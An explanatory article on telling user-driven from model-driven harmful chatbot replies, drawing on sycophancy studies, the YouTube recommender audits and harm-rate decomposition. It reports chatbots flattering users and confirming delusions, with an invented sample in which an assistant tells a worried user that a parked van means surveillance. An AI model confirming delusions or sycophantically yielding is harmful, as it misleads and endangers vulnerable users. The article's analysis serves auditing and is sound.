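# Separating user-driven from model-driven harmful outputs in conversational AI

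## What it means to attribute a harmful reply to the user or the model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of text by training on very large collections of writing. Some of their replies do harm by flattering a user into a bad decision, endorsing a delusion or giving dangerous advice. Attributing such a reply means finding out what produced it, especially how much it depended on the model and how much on what the user had written. Developers, outside auditors and courts all face this problem, often with little evidence beyond the transcript.

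In an invented exchange, a user writes that the same grey van has been parked across the street for three days and that it is starting to feel deliberate. The assistant answers that three days is no coincidence, that the pattern fits surveillance, and that the user is right to trust the feeling. The user replies that this also explains the clicking on the phone line and asks who could be behind it.

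Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one cluster, the assistant confirmed stories of stalking and surveillance, treating technical glitches and social media activity as proof, while users went from a first suspicion to elaborate accounts of persecution. Such cases are rare: conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in any way made up 0.076% of the total. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, three of whom felt that someone was watching them. The paper describes the delusions in these logs as "often co-created or encouraged by the chatbot", which doesn't specify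 what the user and the chatbot each contributed.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Before the model generates anything, the software around it assembles one long text, called the context. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator. Many products add stored memory, which is notes about the user from earlier conversations. The earlier turns of the current conversation follow, including the assistant's own replies, and the latest message comes last. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

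Every reply therefore depends on the model, the context and some chance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect of chance by running 876 harmful requests twenty times each on four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. Stability also varied by topic, from requests for copyrighted text, which were by far the least stable, to requests about self-harm, which were the most stable. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how a large commercial model would handle paranoia, but it does show why one reply is weak evidence of what a model usually does. For the van exchange, it is more useful to ask how often the model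 would confirm the surveillance if it received the same context many times.

The user is also only one of several parties who write the context. In *EigenBench* (2025), five models each ran under five different persona instructions, and the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in their scores for value alignment, while the model accounted for 21%. The personas included a utilitarian and a Taoist. With milder instructions, the model would presumably have accounted for more of the variation. Context can also come from stored memory. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and asked several models for personal advice with and without that history. Memory profiles were associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% increase from Claude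 Sonnet 4, but no significant change in GPT 5.1. If a stored note recorded that the user in the van exchange had once feared a neighbour, the model would have had context that an evaluator with only the transcript could not see.

### Three questions about the same reply

People who argue over whether the user or the model caused a harmful reply tend to conflate three questions: who first introduced the harmful content, whether another model would have replied the same way to the same words, and whether this model would have replied that way to other users.

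The transcript can show who introduced the content if the evaluator specifies what that content is. The user brought up the van and the feeling that it was deliberate. The assistant introduced the word "surveillance" and assured the user that the feeling was right. The evaluator will therefore name the user if the content is the idea of being watched, and the assistant if it is the assertion that the idea is true. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants distorted reality mostly by validating what users already believed, and less often by inventing things. Counting who raised an idea first will therefore attribute the harm to users in many conversations where the assistant's confirmation caused it. A scoring rule can also bias the result in advance. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a severe distortion of reality requires the assistant to confirm a delusion or fabricate information, while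 a severe distortion of value judgement requires the user to hand over moral judgement systematically.

Whether another model would have replied the same way is a counterfactual question, which an evaluator can test by sending the same messages to other models. If most of them point out that vans usually park for ordinary reasons and ask how the user has been sleeping, then confirming the surveillance was peculiar to this model. If they all confirm it, the model is not unusual, but that is little evidence that it isn't at fault, since models trained in similar ways can share a fault. The available comparisons suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play 30 kinds of user, nearly all of them with signs of a mental illness, in conversations with nine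 chatbots. On a scale of concerning behaviour from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 scored worst.

Comparing the ordinary usage records of two models can't show how much of the difference in harm comes from the models themselves, because the topics users bring are a confound, a factor whose effect can be mistaken for the model's. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A model whose users mostly write code would therefore look safer in its logs than one whose users ask about their marriages, even if both would answer any given message identically.

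The question about other users keeps the model the same and changes the person, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same queries with different user profiles attached, and most of the sycophancy appeared whichever profile the model had. Only 5.5% of cases were specific to a profile, meaning that a quarter of the personas or fewer triggered them. That fits a finding by Jain and colleagues that some models became more agreeable even after a synthetic conversation that had nothing to do with the user. But Weilnhammer and colleagues saw much worse behaviour from models when simulated users showed signs of psychosis or mania than when they showed signs of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and significantly less bad behaviour with a healthy control user than with the vulnerable users. The personalization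 study changed only the description of the user and kept the question the same, while Weilnhammer and colleagues changed everything the user wrote. Perhaps models respond more to how the user talks than to who the user is, though neither experiment tests this directly.

Suppose an evaluator asks all three questions about the van exchange. The user raised the suspicion, and this model confirmed it. Most other models do not confirm it when sent the same words. When another user mentions the van without adding that it feels deliberate, this model talks about parking permits, so whether it goes along depends on how the user writes. Someone who reported only one of these results could accurately call the reply user-driven or model-driven, depending on which one they reported.

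All of this concerns the reply, not its effect on the user. The user might have connected the clicking phone line to the van whatever the assistant said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) treats that possibility as the main alternative to the view that user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Testing it takes far more than one exchange.

### Why "the user asked for it" does not settle the matter

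A common defence of a chatbot is that the user led it to the harmful reply. The user in the example did steer the model, in the sense that something in their messages made that kind of reply more likely. Much steering is not deliberate. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. Few people consider the model's weaknesses when choosing between a statement and a question.

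But steering only works on a model that yields to it, and yielding is itself a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to reply in a certain way to a certain kind of context. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass is fragile, or disposed to break when struck, if it would break were someone to strike it. The blow is part of what fragility means, so the fact that a blow broke the glass does not show that the glass was sturdy. Similarly, a model that agrees a user is under surveillance whenever the user hints at it has a disposition to do so, and the hint is the condition that brings it out.

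The same structure appears in definitions of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or independence. Warmth alone does not qualify. Since this definition requires a cue from the user, the cue cannot excuse the model's reply.

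Experiments support the idea that models differ in how much they yield to users. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same personal situations and opinions in eight framings, such as a request for reassurance, a show of distress, or an instruction to judge independently. They measured how sycophantic each model was under the neutral framing and how often its verdict on the same situation changed with the framing. Some models affirmed the user almost regardless of framing, while others were moderately sycophantic under the neutral framing but changed their verdicts when the user pressured them.

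Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices such as what to name a cat. When the user began by saying they had chosen a name, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the models. Parikh also tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines. The base models, trained only to predict text, showed no detectable difference in agreement between a tentative user (one who ends on "maybe?") and a confident one ("right?"). After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, all four agreed more with the tentative user, by 10 to 28 points. Since the prompts were the same at each stage, the difference came from training, which the developer controls.

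Even so, a single number may not adequately describe a model. In the medical questions of *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model. In single-turn tests, a question one standard deviation above average had about 67 times the odds of a sycophantic answer, and a model one standard deviation above average had about 3.2 times the odds. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that a summary score for a tendency depends on the mix of situations in the test. A statement about a disposition should therefore name the kind of context it applies to. Such a statement describes only behaviour, because the same compliant output can come from quite different internal processes, including one that merely responds to signs of a test (*Functional Emotion Without Character*, 2026).

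A harmful reply is harder to attribute to the model when the user worked hard to get it. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a styrofoam dish is not fragile but would break if struck, because someone nearby hates the sound and would tear it apart. Suppose a person spends forty messages building a spy story, pastes in instructions to stay in character and regenerates the answer until the assistant confirms the surveillance. The reply is real and shows that the model can produce such text under that much pressure, but it is weak evidence of what the model tells someone who is worried about a van. Even without the other pressure, regenerating 200 times gives about a 63% chance of getting at least one instance of a reply that comes up once in 200 draws on average. The simulated users of Weilnhammer and colleagues had instructions to elicit failures, so the study's scores partly measure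 resistance to pressure. Real users can also press hard, and some of those whom Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within a few months.

A model can also appear safer than it is. Just as packing material keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile, a filter or strict system prompt can hide a model's tendency to confirm delusions until another operator runs the model without that safeguard.

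### Cause, blame and what follows

Identifying the causes of a harmful reply does not settle who is to blame. Anglo-American courts ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and then whether the link between them is of a kind that should carry responsibility, which is the question of proximate cause. In the van exchange, the user's remark and the model's readiness to agree were both necessary for the confirmation, so both caused it. The user, who may be ill and was asking for help, bears little or no blame for the remark. Nobody can sensibly blame the model, which is not a person, so blame on that side depends on what the people who trained it, wrote its system prompt or released it could foresee, and what they did about it.

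Knowing the cause of harmful replies matters most for choosing a remedy. If the model gives in to users where other models do not, or gives in to nearly everyone, the developer has reason to retrain it. If the cause is the product around the model, changing the instructions or memory may be cheaper and work better. In a test in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model that had endorsed both sides of an issue under a casual, friendly framing agreed in only 5% of cases under a neutral framing and 2% under one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. Where harmful replies cluster among users in a particular state, such as mania, the company can also direct help to them, for example by recognising the signs earlier and pointing to human support. A company that attributes every harmful reply to its users will leave a pliable model in service, and a fault in the memory feature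 may return if the company retrains the model to fix it.

Attribution also matters for legal liability, now that users and families have taken chatbot companies to court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes rules that developed around human defendants, and courts will have to decide how far they apply to chatbots. Under these rules, when several acts were each necessary for a harm, the law commonly holds each wrongdoer liable for all of it. A victim's unusual pre-existing frailty does not excuse a defendant either, a principle lawyers put as "you take your victim as you find him". That principle would count against a company that defended the reply about the van by pointing to the user's paranoia, unless the company could show that the user would have come to the same harm anyway.

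## What the dispute over YouTube's recommendations taught auditors

An earlier dispute, over YouTube, also concerned whether a user would have come to the same harm anyway. The site's recommender system picks videos for each user, on the homepage and in a sidebar next to the video that is playing. YouTube has said that its recommendations account for 70% of viewing time. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The charge was that the recommender led people who came for ordinary videos to extreme ones. The rival explanation was that these people wanted extreme videos and would have found them whatever YouTube recommended.

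Early evidence fitted both explanations. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) processed more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels and found that commenters consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. But users would leave the same pattern of comments whether the recommender had steered them to the extreme channels or they had sought those channels out. Researchers then tried to separate the two explanations with two kinds of study, whose results seemed to contradict each other.

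### Following recommendations and recording real viewing

One approach was the rule-following audit, which removes the user's choices. The auditor starts from some video, follows the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first, and records where they lead. Many of these audits use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that act as users. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds apiece. It then loaded the homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps.

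The homepages matched the training fairly closely. The first homepage video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts. The trails of up-next videos changed less. Very-right accounts encountered 37% more very-right videos by the end of the trail, but the average slant of those videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

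For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) had real people log in to their own accounts, open a starting video and follow recommendations for more than 20 steps, clicking on whichever one their instructions specified. Liberals and conservatives ended up with slightly different recommendations, and YouTube moved everyone towards moderately conservative videos. The researchers found no evidence that many participants reached extreme content.

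These effects are modest, but they point to the recommender, since nobody in these audits was choosing what to watch. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) concluded that YouTube's recommender can help lead people to problematic content. The findings also depend on how an audit imitates a user. In *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023), real users who searched for antivaccine content received more provaccine videos, and fewer irrelevant ones, than the researchers would have predicted from browsers with no history or from YouTube's data service.

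The other approach was to record what real people watch. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used a desktop panel from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, with 309,813 Americans who had visited YouTube between 2016 and 2019. People came to far-right videos from a page outside YouTube in 41% of cases and from another YouTube video in 36%. Far-right videos were no more common towards the end of long sessions, when the recommender would have had the most chances to influence the viewer. People who mostly watched right-wing or far-right news on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere.

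Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record both what 1,181 US adults watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and what YouTube recommended to them. They distinguished extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" ones, such as those of men's rights activists. People who already subscribed to a channel of the same type accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist ones. The study defined a rabbit hole strictly, as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one being watched, while not subscribed to any channel of that type. Only 3% of participants did this even once.

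Taken together, the panel studies suggest that users drive extreme viewing more than recommendations do, though the evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. The 36% excludes the YouTube homepage, which consists largely of recommendations and came before another 8% of far-right views. In Chen and colleagues' data, pages outside YouTube came before about half of the views of alternative and extremist videos, but also before about 41% of the views of other videos, so arriving from outside is only slightly more typical of extreme content. A subscription may itself result from an earlier recommendation. If the 3% of participants who went down a rabbit hole were representative of YouTube's more than 250 million users in the United States, over 7 million people would have done so in a few months.

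Even with perfect data, neither audits nor panel studies can settle the dispute, because neither compares a real user with a sock puppet that has the same history and follows every recommendation. Suppose a fifth of the videos the sock puppet plays are far right. If a tenth of the videos the user goes on to watch are far right, relying on the recommender makes that user's viewing more extreme. If half are, it makes the user's viewing milder. Audits measure the sock puppet's viewing and panel studies measure the user's, but the two start from different histories.

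### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues obtained both figures in one experiment, reported in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans on a Nielsen desktop panel from October 2021 to December 2022, and selected the 4,583 who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. They cut these users' records into stretches of 120 consecutive videos and sorted the stretches by the political news in the first 60. They ignored the last 60 at this stage to avoid selecting people for what they went on to watch.

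They then chose 125 stretches of viewing history, each from what they call a focal user. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained a low, medium or high amount of far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

For each focal user, four bots with their own YouTube accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos the real user had watched, while the other three followed recommendations instead. One always played the first video in the sidebar, one played a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and one played a random video from the homepage's top 15. Because YouTube gives somewhat different recommendations even to identical accounts, the researchers repeated the procedure up to three times for each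 focal user.

Each video took a partisanship score from its channel. Zero is the average, positive scores are to the right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The researchers then subtracted one path from the other:

preference = partisanship of what the user experienced − partisanship of the recommendation-only path

A positive value means the real user's videos were further to the right than those the recommender would have selected on its own. The estimates were 0.029 for the first sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video, or between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation. On average, a person who let the recommender select every video would have watched less partisan videos.

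These estimates are intercepts from a regression that also included the number of centrist, right and far-right videos in the shared history, so they are not simple averages. When the rule was to always play the first sidebar video, each far-right video in the history added about 0.003 to the gap and each centrist one subtracted about 0.001. Thirty centrist videos would roughly cancel the intercept, while thirty far-right ones would bring the gap to about 0.12, or one and a half standard deviations. The moderating effect therefore comes almost entirely from people who watch a lot of far-right content. The gap did not change as the paths went on. But the regression explained only 3 to 7% of the variation in the gap, so it can't reliably predict any one person's viewing.

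A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history, then switched to videos from a centrist user's history. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist user's, and this took no longer when the far-right history was four times as long. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. These recommendations lasted longer when the far-right history was longer.

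The sidebar may change quickly because viewing history had little influence on it to begin with, rather than because that influence fades. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had sock puppets watch 40 videos on a single topic. This significantly increased the topic's share of the homepage but had little effect on the recommendations next to a video. If the sidebar depends mostly on the video that is playing, it will turn centrist when the viewer starts playing centrist videos, whatever the viewer watched before.

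### The amplification paradox

The bots showed that blindly following recommendations differs from real viewing, but they did not show why an audit might find a bias towards extreme content that real viewing does not reflect. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation based on a simulation with 600 users and 600 items. The items belong to five topics, from far left to far right. Each item has a utility for each user, which measures how much that user values it. Items at the two extremes have high utility for a few users and almost none for everyone else.

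The simulated recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose past consumption is most similar to a given user's and scores each item by how many of those ten have consumed it, giving more weight to the closest matches. It then offers the user 20 items they have not yet consumed. Real recommenders are far more complicated, but many work partly on this principle, called collaborative filtering.

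In the first simulation, new users pick from the 20 items at random, much as a rule-following bot does. Whatever topic they start with, they see more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who start with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth.

In the second simulation, users are more likely to pick an item the more they value it. The recommender now rarely offers extreme items to users who start in the centre, and those users rarely choose them. To judge whether the recommender amplifies a topic, the researchers calculated how much of it a user would consume if there were no recommender and the user chose from the whole catalogue:

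relative utility of a topic = the user's total utility for items in the topic ÷ the user's total utility for all items

If a topic's relative utility for a user is 25% and it makes up 50% of what the user consumes, the recommender has amplified it. In the second simulation, consumption of the extreme topics never exceeded their relative utility, and on average the recommender reduced that consumption. The same recommender can therefore favour extreme content in an audit and reduce its consumption in actual use. This result depends on the topic having a small audience, not on its political content. The researchers suggest the same might happen with videos on Japanese carpentry.

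Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an existence proof, since it shows that a simple mechanism could produce both sets of findings. They tried only one set of parameters and, more seriously, the simulated users' tastes never change. The model therefore cannot produce radicalisation, so it is no evidence that radicalisation doesn't happen. But it does undermine the inference from "a bot that follows recommendations reaches extreme videos" to "recommendations lead people to extreme videos".

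### How far the conclusion holds

From the bot experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, at least since 2019. The word "preference" is questionable, because the control bot's path comes from a person who was using YouTube with its recommender on. That person probably reached some of the videos by accepting recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. In their preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) had more accurately called this term the user's "experience" on the platform.

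The subtraction therefore compares a person who uses recommendations, searches, subscriptions and outside links with a bot that uses only recommendations. This is a sound way to estimate what would happen if the person stopped choosing, but the experiment has no condition that shows what the person would have watched on YouTube without a recommender or with a different one.

The control bot also plays a fixed list of videos regardless of what YouTube recommends, so the experiment leaves out the case where the recommender offers a range of videos and the user picks the most extreme. Data from Chen and colleagues suggest this happens. When participants were watching an extremist channel, 54% of the recommendations shown were for alternative or extremist videos, but 74% of the recommendations they followed were. The position of a video on the page may explain part of the difference. Still, it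 looks as though the recommender supplied the options and users picked the more extreme ones, and a bot that follows a rule would not capture this combination.

Timing also limits what these studies can show about the recommender Tufekci wrote about. In 2019 YouTube changed that system to show less of what it called borderline content, and it reported that watch time from recommendations of such content fell by half. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2020) used panel data from before the change, in which the far-right share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, but those records do not include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. Chen and colleagues recorded recommendations, but only in 2020, when, as they point out, the people most susceptible to a rabbit hole might already have been subscribers. Nobody can now run counterfactual bots on the YouTube of 2018,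 so we may never know whether the early alarm was justified at the time.

An average can also hide a small group that behaves differently. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The bot experiment handled this better than most by deliberately including heavy far-right viewers, but only 17 of its focal users were in the highest group. If the recommender pushed one user in a thousand towards extremism and everyone else towards more moderate videos, the experiment's results would very probably have shown only the moderating effect.

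### Experiments that control what people see

Randomising the recommendations can avoid the problem of histories that the recommender has already shaped. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 participants. In the first three, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some participants received a balanced set of recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue, and others a slanted set, with three on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other.

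Slanted recommendations made the liberal share of the videos people chose 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. Random clicking would have shifted the share by about 12 points, which is about as much as it shifted among conservatives and about twice as much as among liberals. This qualifies the conclusion from the bots, because people watch more one-sided videos when a recommender offers them more, even if YouTube's actual recommender has a moderating effect.

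Participants' opinions hardly changed. The few statistically significant effects of the slanted recommendations were shifts of 0.03 to 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, where participants watched a fixed sequence, videos that became more extreme had no more effect than videos that stayed equally extreme. But the sessions in the first three experiments lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. The accounts of radicalisation that started the dispute described months or years of viewing, so these results are mainly evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly change many people's minds.

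*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2022 audit, compared what real users saw when they chose videos themselves with what they saw when they followed a rule. The users' own behaviour was the main reason that liberals and conservatives saw somewhat different political content. But the recommender kept supplying videos similar to the one playing, which drew users deeper into a topic. The audit therefore found a user-driven effect on the ideology of the videos people saw and an algorithm-driven effect on their topic, so an auditor who asks whether "the algorithm" is to blame, without specifying the outcome, could reach either conclusion.

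Language models have since given auditors a way to study how a platform responds to users without recruiting any. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with studying real people: their age, politics and behaviour are hard to separate, and the platform has already partly shaped their record of likes and follows. The researchers therefore specified the behaviour in advance, creating 14 personas from census and survey data and giving each one to OpenAI's GPT-4o as a fixed prompt. The model then ran 80 accounts per persona on the social network X for 24 days around the US election of November 2024. For every post, it decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Within a persona, some accounts displayed a different age, gender or location, while the prompt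 stayed the same. If those accounts received different posts, the displayed detail had caused the difference.

The accounts saw more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. This result doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the algorithmic feed also includes posts from authors the account doesn't follow. Changing the displayed age, gender or location had almost no effect on average across the personas. But when the researchers looked at one persona at a time, they found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. These effects went in different directions, so they partly cancelled out in the average. The method's main weakness is that GPT-4o may not behave as the people it imitates would. Comparing accounts with the same prompt is still fair, but it shows only how X treats someone who behaves like GPT-4o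 playing that persona.

### From recommenders to chatbots

The design of the counterfactual bots also works well for chatbots. An evaluator can give two models, or two versions of a user, the same past, then change one thing and compare what follows. In some ways this is easier than on YouTube, where auditors had to create accounts and have bots watch dozens of videos to give the accounts a shared history. A chatbot's past is text in its context, and an evaluator who has all of that text can give it to the model a hundred times. Old versions are also easier to recover, because a developer that has kept a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can run the model again years later. Outside auditors depend on the developer to keep old versions and make them available.

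As with YouTube, the system may already have shaped the history that an evaluator examines. In the van exchange, the user mentioned the clicking on the phone line only after the assistant had confirmed the surveillance. Attributing that message entirely to the user repeats the mistake of treating an accepted recommendation as pure preference. The warning about averages may matter even more for chatbots, because severe cases were so rare in the Claude data that a test with a few hundred typical users would probably include none.

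The subtraction does not work for chatbots, because there is no chatbot-only path to subtract. A recommender selects from existing videos, so the researchers could record a recommendation-only path by using a bot that kept accepting its selections without expressing any wish of its own. A chatbot ordinarily writes nothing until it receives a message, and any message makes some replies more likely than others. Even "go on", sent after the assistant has confirmed the surveillance, suggests that the user accepts the answer. Two chatbots can talk to each other, but then one of them is playing the user. An evaluator therefore has to choose some user as the baseline, and the result will depend on that choice.

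Measuring harm also takes more work for a chatbot. Researchers studying YouTube could label about a thousand channels and apply the labels to hundreds of thousands of videos. A chatbot's replies are new text, so researchers must have each one assessed by people or by a judge model, which is a language model that scores replies against a written rubric.

The panel studies also relied on evidence that chatbots don't provide. When someone reached an extreme video through a link on another site, that was a reason to think the recommender had not led them there. Other people had made the videos, and a determined viewer could reach them without any recommendation, so showing that viewers had sought them out was some evidence that the recommender was not responsible. Showing that a user sought confirmation of a delusion is much weaker evidence that a chatbot was not responsible, because the model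 writes the reply that confirms the delusion, even if the user brought it from an online forum.

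## Choosing the comparison and splitting a harm rate

A chatbot's harm rate is the share of its conversations that a stated rule classes as harmful. Users can raise this rate by bringing the chatbot different topics. If the rate rises after a company releases a new model, the new model may be worse, the users may have changed, or both. Fairly simple arithmetic can divide the rise between the model and the users, but only to a limited extent.

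### The harm rate as a weighted sum

A model fails more often in some kinds of conversation than in others, so the calculation starts by sorting conversations into kinds:

overall harm rate = sum over all kinds of (share of conversations of that kind × the model's harm rate on that kind)

The user mix is the share of conversations of each kind. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has only two kinds, ordinary chats and chats in which the user seeks validation. At first, 95% are ordinary. The old model's harm rate is 0.1% on ordinary chats and 4% on validation-seeking ones, so its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%. Later, validation-seeking chats make up 10% of the total, and a new model has harm rates of 0.2% on ordinary chats and 10% on validation-seeking ones. The overall rate is now 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.18%, which is four times the earlier rate and 0.885 percentage points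 higher.

To split the rise in the harm rate between the users and the model, the evaluator also needs the rates for two combinations that never occurred: the new model with the old users, and the old model with the new users.

| | Old user mix (95/5) | New user mix (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.295% | 0.49% |
| New model | 0.69% | 1.18% |

Changing only the model adds 0.395 points, and changing only the users adds 0.195. That leaves 0.295 points that appear only when both change. (This figure equals the starting rate by coincidence.) In general:

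model part = sum of old share × (new rate − old rate)

user-mix part = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate

joint part = sum of (new share − old share) × (new rate − old rate)

The joint part is large here because the new model is worse than the old one mainly on validation-seeking chats, which also became more common. Out of every 100,000 conversations, 5,000 more are now validation-seeking, and the new model's harm rate on those is 6 percentage points higher than the old model's, which adds 300 harmful conversations. Subtracting 5 for the ordinary chats they replaced leaves 295. Keeping either the old model or the old user mix would have prevented these 295.

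Demographers have used this method for decades. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes how Evelyn Kitagawa developed it in 1955 to answer questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different ages. One version of her method had a separate component for the interaction. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on regression, which researchers have since used widely to study wage gaps. Kitagawa's calculation needs only the shares and the rates, so a chatbot company could publish these figures without disclosing any conversations.

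### What to do with the joint part

Many published decompositions have only two parts, so the joint part has been included in one or both of them. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the original Oaxaca-Blinder scheme assigns all of it to one factor or the other. This choice can change which factor appears to account for most of the rise. If an evaluator changes the model first and then the users, 0.395 points are attributed to the model and 0.49 to the users, or 55% of the rise. If the evaluator changes the users first, 0.195 points are attributed to the users and 0.69 to the model, or 78% of the rise.

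A common compromise is the Shapley rule from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. With two factors, each gets half of the joint part, so the model's share becomes 0.395 + 0.1475 = 0.5425 points and the users' share 0.195 + 0.1475 = 0.3425. Kitagawa's two-part formula gives the same result because it weights each difference by the average of the two groups. But the equal split is a convention, chosen because it treats the two factors alike. The calculation uses only the four rates in the table. Better data would make those rates more precise, but could not show that the model's true contribution was 0.5425 rather than 0.395 or 0.69.

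Reporting three parts is more honest, but the evaluator still has to make choices. Jann (2008) notes that the three-part formula takes the viewpoint of one of the two groups. The figures above start from the old model and the old users. Starting from the new model and the new users instead, the model part is 0.69, the user-mix part 0.49 and the joint part −0.295. The joint part also depends on whether the evaluator measures the change in points or as a multiple. The new model alone multiplies the harm rate by about 2.34 and the new users alone by about 1.66. Multiplied together, these factors give 3.89, nearly the whole fourfold increase. The joint part is a third of the rise in points, but as a multiple it is only about 1.03.

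In the worked case both parts are positive whichever order the evaluator chooses, but that isn't guaranteed. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset and five statistical models. With every model, there was at least one subset in which a part changed sign depending on the reference group. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. The men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap with women as the reference but subtracted 0.7 with men as the reference, although this last figure was not statistically significant.

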